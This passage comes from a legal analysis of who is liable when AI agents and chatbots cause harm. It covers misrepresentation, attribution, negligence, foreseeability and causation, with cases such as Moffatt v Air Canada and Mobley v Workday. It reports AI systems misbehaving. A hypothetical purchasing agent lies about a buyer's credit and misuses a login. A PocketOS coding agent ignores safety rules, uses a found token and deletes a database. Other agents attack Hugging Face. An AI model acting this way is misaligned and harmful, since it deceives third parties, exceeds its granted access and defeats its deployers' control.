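The effect could be much larger for unauthorized access. If a court applied the same substitution to a criminal hacking statute, engineers could commit a crime by failing to contain a test properly. Ayres and Balkin do not analyze such a case, and their argument is more convincing for civil liability. Of the three proposals, theirs most clearly dispenses with the mental state, which makes it easier to evaluate because a court or legislature can see which requirement it would be giving up.

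### Who knew that the credit statement was false

Under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, the supplier's lawyer could not use the programmers' knowledge to show that the statement was a lie. The developer's engineers did not know the wholesaler, and whoever set up the purchasing agent told it to secure stock, not to misstate the wholesaler's credit.

The wholesaler's finance manager probably knew the true state of its credit but did not know that the agent had sent a statement, just as the owner in *Armstrong* did not know what his agent had told the buyer. An English court would not combine the manager's knowledge with the agent's statement to find fraud. Under the reasoning in *Walters*, it would also not be enough that everyone at the wholesaler knew AI agents sometimes get things wrong.

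The best evidence is the agent's log line about the wholesaler's true credit. In *Walters*, by contrast, nothing suggested that ChatGPT had registered the truth. If a human clerk had written that line in a notebook, it would almost settle the question of knowledge. But to use the agent's log against the wholesaler, the lawyer must persuade a court to treat information in the agent as the wholesaler's knowledge, and current law gives little support for that.

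The proposals would give the supplier different arguments. Under Gervais and Nay's factors, the supplier could point out that the agent went far beyond its instruction and tried one improper method after another to get the stock. A court sympathetic to their approach could find the agent's conduct intentional, though it would still need the log line to show that the agent had the true figures. Mukherjee and Chang would focus on the wholesaler's decision to let the agent send credit statements without review, which is good evidence of carelessness but poor evidence of fraud.

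Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers part of the claim. The supplier's reliance was a foreseeable consequence of the statement, so the law would presume that the agent intended it. The statement's falsity is not a consequence, so the court would have to ask instead whether the wholesaler had acted reasonably. The supplier would probably win. But the same rule would also make a wholesaler liable if its agent had misread a spreadsheet and sent the wrong figure. Under *Derry v Peek*, a clerk who honestly made that mistake would not have committed deceit. The wholesaler would then face a stricter rule for using software than for using a clerk, although Ayres and Balkin's stated aim is to prevent people from getting an easier rule by using software.

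A legislature could avoid much of this by shifting the burden of proof, as lawmakers in Rhode Island have proposed with a presumption about an AI system's mental state. English law already does something similar for false statements that lead to a contract. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that makes such a statement is liable for the other side's loss unless it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. Penningtons Manches Cooper reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce counts misrepresentation among the doctrines flexible enough for many AI disputes.

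If the false credit statement persuaded the supplier to sell to the wholesaler on credit, this is a much better claim than deceit. The supplier would not have to prove what anybody knew. The wholesaler would have to prove that it honestly and reasonably believed a statement none of its staff had seen, and its finance manager presumably knew the figures were wrong. The supplier would still have to persuade the court that the wholesaler made the statement, even though an AI agent wrote and sent it.

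## Pleading the AI system's output as the company's own act

The supplier's misrepresentation claim depends on showing that the wholesaler itself made the false credit statement. The AI system's lack of legal duties need not prevent this, because companies have long made statements through things that owe no duties, such as price tags, timetables and recorded phone messages. When a railway prints the wrong departure time, the railway has made the false statement, even though a timetable cannot commit a wrong.

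A lawyer who pleads attribution of acts asks a court to treat an AI system's output as the company's own conduct. The company would then be the primary wrongdoer, so the claim can succeed even if, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does.

A company can act only through someone or something else, so courts need rules for attributing acts and knowledge to it. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, had to decide whether a fund management company knew about shares that two of its employees had bought without telling the board. Lord Hoffmann held that the answer depends on whose act or knowledge the particular legal rule was meant to count as the company's. The case concerned human employees, but its approach gives a judge a reason to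 count automated messages too, at least where companies could otherwise avoid a rule by automating.

US legislatures have settled much of this question for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. Tort claimants have no such statute, so they have to rely on judges.

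### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It incorrectly told him he could apply for the reduced fare after buying his ticket. He later asked the airline for the difference and eventually claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", as Business Law Today recounts, but refused to pay because the chatbot had also linked to a page with the correct rule.

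Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that he had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct information was on its website, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own conduct, and called this "a remarkable submission". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) reproduces the passage. The separate-entity theory was Rivers's reading of a defence that the airline had not explained, though many later accounts present it as the airline's own argument. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it.

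To hold the airline liable, Rivers still had to find negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners lists its elements as a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance, and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. On carelessness, he held that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees.

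*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is well known for such a small case. The tribunal decides small claims, mostly online, and its decisions do not bind any court. Air Canada also told the tribunal little about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt's exchange with it took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older and more predictable kind of program. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how much care a company can take over a system whose answers it cannot predict.

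### Google's summaries

The Munich Regional Court heard a case about such a system, Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. Some of these summaries linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. According to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the court found that the system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies.

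German courts have long protected search engines from most liability for the content of other people's websites, at least until someone notifies the search engine of a problem. Google invoked that protection. It also argued that users could check the sources themselves and knew not to trust AI output blindly.

The court rejected these defences in a judgment dated May 28, 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, it gave three grounds: the overviews were newly worded, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave victims with no legal remedy. The last ground is almost exactly the liability gap. The websites had never accused the publishers of anything and the AI system could not be sued, so the publishers would have had no one to hold liable unless the accusation counted as Google's own statement.

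Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, stresses that the court held Google directly liable. The court issued an interim injunction against repeating the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google announced in June that it would appeal, and a spokesperson told Ars Technica that the decision was "not yet final", according to Security Management.

The Munich ruling comes from a court of first instance, which did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. In German law, a person can generally get an injunction against a continuing false accusation without proving fault, so the case depended almost entirely on whether the AI system's output counted as Google's own statement. If the publishers sued for damages for lost business, they would normally have to prove fault as well. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated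 False Claims* (2026) describes a similar Hamburg ruling against the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after the chatbot falsely claimed that a German association received government funding.

English defamation law would probably reach a similar result. The Taskforce's test for publication is whether the defendant "participated in, or authorised" it. Google seems to have participated, because it designed the system that writes the overviews and puts them on its own page. A company that had only licensed a model to somebody else's website would have a better defence. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), the High Court held that internet service providers had not published what their customers posted, because they had only carried the words passively. A model developer does more, because its model composes the words, but it may have no control over where they appear.

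An English defamation claimant generally does not have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false, so proving that the company published it can be most of the case. Canadian law is similar, which may help the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) notes that MacIsaac is suing in Ontario because a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Proving publication helps much less in the United States. Mark Walters could have persuaded the Georgia court that ChatGPT's false accusation was OpenAI's own statement and still lost, because he also had to prove fault.

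Schneier would attribute the acts of AI agents in general to the companies that use them. He argues that a company is liable for the mistakes of human writers it hires and should not escape liability by replacing them with software. That is a good argument for changing the law, but it relies on cases where the company was liable for an employee's wrong. The Munich court held that Google was the speaker, so its result did not depend on comparing software to employees.

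### A promise that did not bind the company

In June 2025, a Chinese user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real, promised to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot. He argued that the false information had misled him and that he was entitled to the promised compensation.

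The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, it reasoned that the AI "does not possess civil subject status", meaning it is not a legal person. City News Service quotes the court's conclusion that an AI system therefore "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". The promise was not the company's either because, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, nobody had authorized the chatbot to make binding promises. Neither side appealed this first-instance judgment, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that it is final.

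Rivers and the Hangzhou judges agreed that a chatbot is not a legal person, but Rivers attributed its words to the airline, while the Hangzhou judges attributed them to no one. The outcomes differed partly because Liang wanted to enforce a promise, which binds a company only if the company meant to be bound or led the other side to think so. Moffatt complained of false information, which misleads people whether or not anyone intended to give it. The chatbots also served different purposes. An airline puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, so users can reasonably take the answers as the airline's own. No sensible user would think that a technology company had decided to pay 100,000 yuan if its chatbot was wrong about the location of a campus.

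Liang's claim about the false information failed for other reasons. CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* explains that the court treated the output as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered concrete damage, and he proved neither. Moffatt might have won under the Hangzhou court's approach too, because he had lost money on a ticket and Rivers found that the airline had been careless.

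A wholesaler could cite the Hangzhou ruling and argue that it never authorized its purchasing agent to lie. But it did authorize the agent to negotiate with suppliers, and a buyer's credit is an ordinary subject in such negotiations, so the airline is the closer comparison. The Hangzhou ruling would help the wholesaler more if the agent had promised the supplier a share of the company.

### The vendor as the employers' agent

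Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every company rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone there had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in a federal trial court in California.

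US employment discrimination laws mainly cover employers, and Workday argued that it was not one. But these statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, although she rejected Mobley's alternative argument that it was an employment agency. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing applicants. The law firm Akin notes that she relied heavily on how much of the decision-making Workday's software did.

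In *Mobley v. Workday*, the agent is Workday and not its AI system, as some commentators describe it. Workday is a company that can owe duties and be sued, and the software's rejections matter because they are how Workday does the job its customers gave it. The case therefore avoids the problem that defeats a claim under the employer's rule. The software's autonomy, which California has banned as a defence, also counted against Workday, because the more independently the software acted, the more Workday looked like an agent and the less it looked like the seller of a tool.

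Attributing the rejections to Workday helps Mobley's case considerably because the claim is one of disparate impact. Under such a claim, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody meant it to. The court can count the rejections as Workday's without having to find discriminatory intent in the software or its makers.

Mobley has not yet proved any discrimination, and no court has ordered a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Workday can challenge this after discovery, when each side obtains the other's evidence, by showing that the applicants' situations differ too much. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination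 statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts had agreed, though neither covers California. Judge Lin let the claims continue. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up her March 2026 order as "not much, carry on". As of April, the case was still in discovery, with no settlement or trial date reported, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*.

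### What the Federal Trade Commission has said

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken a position much like Rivers's. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he said at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed to have lost control of a system, the logs later showed that it had followed its instructions.

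That last claim is doubtful. OpenAI found that its agents had departed from the goals of their tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. Brinsa describes another incident, from April 2026, in which a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ignored written safety rules, found a password-like token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's main database. Ferguson's legal conclusion can still hold, because someone at PocketOS had given the agent access to the company's systems. But comparing an agent to a tool works less well in the hard cases, where the agent doesn't do what its user tells it.

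The agency's text is more cautious than the chairman's remarks. In mid-2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI output and invited comments until July 31. The proposal concerns models that answer consumers' questions, not agents that act for a business. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC thinks consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it distorts the output to serve an undisclosed objective. An incorrect output alone does not necessarily break the law. On this approach, the deception lies in what the company led people to expect from the system, so an error about two Munich publishers might not count as deception.

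Ferguson also doesn't want to make the developer liable for everything its customers do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the tool to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

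Ferguson's remarks in Austin have no legal force, although the FTC has since acted on its interest in agents. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* covers the agency's later demands for evidence. None of this gives the supplier a claim, because only the FTC can enforce the statute he was discussing.

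### A car that "drove in such a negligent manner"

On December 7, 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle behind a Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco. The car was driving itself, with a human safety driver at the wheel. It began to change lanes to the left, and Nilsson rode forward. He said the car then veered back into his lane and knocked him down, injuring his neck and shoulder. In its report to California regulators, General Motors blamed Nilsson for trying to pass before it was safe.

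Nilsson sued General Motors in a federal trial court in January 2018. His complaint, as quoted by Lemberg Law, which represented him, alleged that the company owed him a duty to have its vehicle obey traffic laws, and breached that duty because the vehicle "drove in such a negligent manner" that it hit him. The company agreed to settle within months, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Settles Suit with Motorcyclist Hit By Autonomous Vehicle in California* (2018), so no judge ruled on whether a car can drive negligently or what would follow if it did.

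*Nilsson v. General Motors* is a useful test of attribution because the company said nothing to Nilsson. If a judge had agreed that the car's movements were General Motors' own, that would have established that General Motors moved a car into a motorcyclist's path. People who do that are liable only if they were careless, so the judge would still have had to decide what carelessness means for a company whose car drives itself.

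A court could ask whether a careful human driver would have made the same movement. That test would help Nilsson, but it judges the car's conduct as if a human had done it and makes the company pay. This is a rule of imputed fault, and it does not follow automatically from treating the car's movement as the company's act. The court could instead ask whether General Motors took reasonable care in designing, testing and supervising the car. Nilsson would then have an ordinary negligence claim, and it would hardly matter whether the lane change counted as the company's act. His complaint avoided choosing between these tests by describing a duty to have the car obey the law, which comes close to a guarantee that it would.

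The same problem is milder when the AI system's output is a statement. Rivers still had to find that the airline was careless, but its website showed that the chatbot was wrong, and a company can reasonably be expected to get its own fares right. Nilsson's lawyers, by contrast, would have needed evidence about sensors, software and traffic to show what a careful company would have done.

Computer intrusions are harder still, because the main US hacking statute requires intent. Attributing an agent's login to the company that deployed it establishes that the company entered an account without permission, but not that it did so intentionally, so a prosecutor could still fail to prove a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised the problem at a Senate subcommittee hearing in the fall of 2026. As Zweifel-Keegan reports, Ohm agreed that AI agents do not act independently of their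 creators, but testified that the hacking laws are poorly suited to making anyone liable for what agents do.

### The supplier's claim against the wholesaler

The supplier's lawyer should therefore plead each of the purchasing agent's acts separately. The credit statement is the easiest to attribute to the wholesaler. It was sent from the wholesaler's email account and in the wholesaler's name, it described the wholesaler's finances, and it helped to obtain stock that the wholesaler wanted. A court that accepts the instrument theory, under which software is only a tool, has no one else to treat as the speaker.

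If the statement persuaded the supplier to sell on credit under an English contract, treating it as the company's own supplies the step missing from the claim under the Misrepresentation Act. Without such a contract, the supplier could sue for negligent misstatement, as Moffatt in effect did. The leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), was about a careless statement of a company's creditworthiness. The bank that gave the reference escaped liability only because it had disclaimed responsibility.

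A wholesaler might copy the bank and add a line to its agent's emails saying that an AI system wrote them and that readers should verify the contents. Judges have disagreed about such warnings. The Georgia court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings in *Walters*, while the Munich court was not persuaded by the argument that everyone knows AI can be wrong. A warning should help the wholesaler less than it helped OpenAI, because the journalist in *Walters* had documents that contradicted the chatbot, while a supplier may have no way to check a customer's accounts. In an English misrepresentation claim, the wholesaler would also have to show that any contract term excluding its liability was reasonable.

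Attribution is not enough for a claim in deceit, which still requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. It also helps little with the login and the cancelled orders. A court could readily hold that the wholesaler used the supplier's login, since it gave the agent internet access and told it to get stock, but hacking statutes and most torts of deliberate interference with business require an intention that none of its staff had. The supplier may have a better claim in contract. If the wholesaler had agreed to terms of use for the supplier's ordering system that forbade what the agent did, it is in breach regardless of what anyone knew or how careful they were. The rival buyers cannot bring this claim because they had no contract with the wholesaler.

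This pleading is unlikely to work against the developer, because the developer did not speak to the supplier and the email was not sent in its name. Workday's position was different because its customers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it and the statutes expressly covered agents. A company that licenses the same model to everyone has not taken over the wholesaler's purchasing in that way. If the wholesaler cannot pay $200,000, the supplier's lawyer will need evidence that the developer itself did something wrong, or a rule that makes the developer pay even if it did not.

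## Proving the company's own negligence or breach of duty

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that people at the wholesaler or the developer did not take reasonable care, but not that the purchasing agent did anything wrong. The agent is only the means by which their carelessness caused harm, as a lorry with worn brakes would be. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that most real examples involve "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", and that this use, or sometimes a decision not to use AI, causes the harm.

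In early August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt, a technology news site, the challenge is working out which person. That matters less in negligence, because several people can be liable for the same loss and a claimant can sue them all.

### The decisions a claimant can attack

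Between buying an AI system and the day it does harm, a company makes many decisions. Five of them give a claimant most of the material for a case:

| Decision | What the claimant tries to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system | It did not suit the task, or nobody checked whether it did | Purchasing records, the developer's documentation, expert evidence on alternatives |
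| Granting access | It had logins, accounts or spending powers that the task did not need | Permission settings, the system's instructions |
| Testing | The company tested too little, or tested a different version from the one it used | Test results, version histories |
| Supervising | Nobody reviewed outputs that could hurt outsiders | Approval settings, activity logs |
| Responding to warnings | People learned of earlier trouble and left the system running | Complaints, incident reports, internal messages |

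*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that whether a deployer was negligent depends mostly on whether it could reasonably rely on the particular agent for the particular task. This question recurs for as long as the agent runs, so reliance that was reasonable at first can later become careless. Herbosch also distinguishes how many outputs someone reviews from how closely they examine each one. For example, a manager who approves 300 emails an hour reviews every email, but too quickly to examine any of them closely.

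Developers have a duty to build reliable software and to tell deployers how to use it safely. Reliability is hard to define, because every system makes some errors and reducing one kind often increases another. A tool that reads medical scans can miss fewer tumours if it raises more false alarms. A claimant's expert therefore has to show that the developer's balance between kinds of error was unreasonable for the expected use, and a single wrong answer doesn't prove that.

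Professionals who use AI must meet the standard of their profession. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a clinician who does not understand a tool will struggle to show reasonable skill in using it. The firm advises clinicians to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with the answer. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) adds other ways to fall short, which are failing to test a system, protect confidential information or tell clients about the use of AI. The Taskforce also thinks a professional can be careless by not using AI, such as a radiologist who ignores an affordable system that is very good at finding cancers.

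All this evidence comes from records that companies write themselves, so they may have a reason to write less. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on them to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises companies to test their systems and record the results, because those records are a crucial defence in a lawsuit. Both can be right, since a company benefits from recording good results but may avoid tests that it suspects will go badly.

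Negligence law reduces the benefit of staying ignorant, because it covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. English courts can go further when a defendant's own breach has left a gap in the evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise that may have damaged a seaman's hearing. The Court of Appeal held that in such a case judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would extend this approach to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs and didn't.

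Developers face a similar dilemma after releasing a product. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has sent out updates to address risks. This could discourage helpful updates. But A&O Shearman thinks developers will worry more about leaving risks unfixed, since a developer that fixes nothing is more likely to hurt someone and to look careless if a court finds a duty anyway.

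### A careless employee or a careless company

Ordinary vicarious liability covers an employee who uses AI carelessly. If one of the wholesaler's buyers emails the supplier an AI-written summary of the company's accounts without checking it, the lawyer can rely on the buyer's own breach of duty.

The purchasing agent's case is harder because perhaps nobody did anything so clearly careless. One employee wrote the instruction, another connected the email account, and each assumed that someone else would review the messages. A claim against the wholesaler for its own negligence fits these facts better. The lawyer can argue that a reasonable company would have assigned someone to review what the agent sent to outsiders, without having to prove which employee should have thought of it. In *Armstrong v Strain*, the Court of Appeal refused to combine different people's knowledge to establish fraud.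 Combining employees' small omissions is less of a problem in negligence, because a company can be careless in leaving a gap between two people's jobs.

### How exactly a company must foresee the harm

The usual defence is that nobody could have expected what the system did. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a heart patient who dies after a hospital's AI scheduling agent wrongly moves them down the list for surgery. The family will describe the risk broadly, as a scheduling error that delays urgent treatment, while the developer will describe it narrowly, as a strange chain of calculations that no engineer had seen. If the court adopts the developer's description, the claim fails.

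Courts have generally preferred the broader description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp to explore the manhole. The lamp fell in and caused an unexpected explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because its workers should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even though the burns came from an explosion. Herbosch relies on the same principle in US law, where a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm.

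The principle leaves room for argument about how wide a category is. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Anyone could have foreseen a harmful splash, but none occurred. A minute or two later, the heat changed the cover chemically and the liquid erupted, burning another worker. Nobody at the time knew this could happen. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the injured man lost, even though he was burned, as the boy in Edinburgh had been.

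An AI developer will cite *Doughty*, but its position is weaker than the factory owner's. The factory owner thought the cover was inert, whereas every developer knows that its models make mistakes and sometimes pursue a goal by improper means. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from a system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It adds that much depends on what the system can do and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it.

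Herbosch argues more broadly that AI needs only targeted changes to tort law, because courts have long dealt with imperfect products and uncertain medical treatment. Part of the argument assumes that each system does one kind of task, so its possible harms are easy to list. An autonomous car can crash, for example, and a diagnostic tool can miss a disease. Herbosch concedes that more autonomous or general systems could cause kinds of harm that nobody can predict.

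The purchasing agent is already more general than a scan reader, but this concession probably doesn't free the wholesaler from liability. The harm an agent can do depends on its access as well as its reasoning, and a company that can't predict the reasoning can still check what access it granted. An agent with an email account can send false statements, and one with internet access can misuse a login.

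Abungu would change more of the law than Herbosch would. Courts in some US states use foreseeability to decide whether the defendant owed a duty, and a finding of no duty can end a case before a jury hears it. Abungu wants those courts to accept, as a general rule, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment. Whether the defendant breached its duty, and how closely the harm followed from the breach, would still depend on the facts.

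The justification is that developers made their systems unpredictable by choosing performance over designs people can understand, and should not benefit from that choice. This is persuasive where a more understandable system would have done the job nearly as well. The most capable models may have no such alternative, and then the argument is about whether the developer should have released the model. Abungu also limits the proposal to personal injury, so it would not help the supplier.

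### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Courts judge a defendant by what a careful person would have known at the time. In 1947 two patients in an English hospital were paralysed after receiving anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. They lost their case, *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), because nobody had known of the danger. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," Lord Justice Denning said. He also said that a hospital that ignored the danger in 1954, when it was well known, would be negligent.

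Companies that use AI agents have likewise had several warnings in a single year. An agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship in March, another deleted PocketOS's database in April, and the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July made international news. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may now treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

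The date of deployment therefore matters a great deal. A wholesaler that set up its agent in 2024 could plausibly say that it had never heard of an agent using somebody else's login, but one that set up its agent in autumn 2026 would sound careless or badly informed if it said the same. The July incidents are imperfect evidence against an ordinary business, because they happened during tests of hacking ability. PocketOS is a better comparison, because its agent was doing routine work for a company that had given it too much access.

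### Proving that more care would have helped

The claimant must also prove that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars have largely avoided this subject because it is extremely difficult to decide whether an AI system caused an accident.

How hard it is to prove the company's fault depends on which decision the claimant challenges. If the wholesaler's mistake was to let credit statements go out unreviewed, nobody needs to understand the model. The finance manager knew the true figures and would presumably have stopped the email if given the chance to review it.

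A claim about poor testing is harder, because the lawyer has to show that better tests would have exposed the problem. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce expects experts to help by rerunning a system under different conditions. Suppose an expert gives the same model the same task 1,000 times, and it lies about the buyer's credit in 40 of them. A company that had tried the task ten times before launch would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a lie. With 17 trials the chance rises just above one half, the civil standard of proof, and with 100 trials it is about 98%. So if a careful company would have run at least 17 realistic trials and acted on any lie, the claimant can probably prove causation without explaining why the model lied. This method fails if the developer has retired the model and nobody can run it.

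English law has two further doctrines for cases where ordinary proof is impossible:

- **Material increase in risk.** In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after several employers exposed them to it. Science could not show whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.
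- **Material contribution to damage.** Several wrongdoers can together cause a harm although none of them can be shown to have made the difference alone. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, describe the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, which carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. The doctrine matters most if there are three such plants and any two would have been enough, because each can then say truthfully that the harm would have happened without it.

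The Taskforce thinks courts could in principle use material contribution for AI harms, and that the opacity of AI might lead them to apply *Fairchild* too. But courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so a supplier that lost money may be unable to rely on it. Herbosch finds a similar limit in the United States, where courts relax the causation requirement mostly in medical cases. One relaxed approach, loss of chance, compensates a patient for a reduced probability of recovery. Herbosch would extend such approaches to other victims of AI, or shift the burden of proof to the company.

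A defendant might still argue that the AI system's own decision broke the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the harm. Mandagere explains that the Taskforce answers this argument with a comparison to children. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous usually remains liable for what the child does with it, even if the child acted deliberately. The comparison works for AI agents because it allows for them to make choices without relieving anyone else of liability.

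### California's section 1714.46 and Utah's rule

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316 and in force since January 2026, covers suits against a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

These words don't give anyone a new claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its only example of an attempt was the separate-entity argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

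TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted section expressly allows a defendant to raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and to present evidence of other people's comparative fault.

The banned argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A wholesaler sued in California could not argue that it didn't cause the loss because the agent chose to lie, but it could use the same logs to argue that no reasonable business would have expected a purchasing agent to lie. It could also blame the developer for supplying a model that lies, while the developer could blame the wholesaler for failing to supervise the model. Yao points out that rejecting autonomy as an excuse does not identify one responsible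 party, and tort law already has ways to divide a loss among several.

The section therefore removes a weak defence but leaves the strongest one, unforeseeability. It may still matter in a jury trial, where jurors might otherwise be inclined to blame the machine. No published ruling appears to have applied the section by early December 2026, although LASST relies on it against OpenAI.

The Utah Legislature acted earlier, passing *S.B. 149* in 2024. The current version is the state code chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A business accused of breaking a consumer law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". In 2026 the legislature passed *S.B. 256*, which extends the idea to libel and slander claims.

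Utah's consumer rule covers fewer cases than California's. It applies only to certain consumer statutes, and it defines generative AI as systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. The supplier could not use it, because its claim is for a debt between businesses. Where the rule applies, it may be more useful than California's, because some consumer laws prohibit misleading statements even if no one was careless. Once the state proves that a business made such a statement, the defense Utah has abolished may be the only one the business had.

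### Duties that a company cannot hand over

In 2000 a ten-year-old girl, Annie Woodland, suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The council was responsible for her school, but the swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an outside contractor, so the council said it was not liable for their mistakes. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) the Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty to see that care was taken of her during school hours, whoever gave the lesson.

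Such duties are rare. They usually protect people who depend on the defendant and cannot control how it looks after them, such as patients, pupils and prisoners. Employers owe one to their staff, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938). A miner had been crushed when haulage machinery started at the end of his shift, and the company could not avoid liability by leaving safety to a qualified manager.

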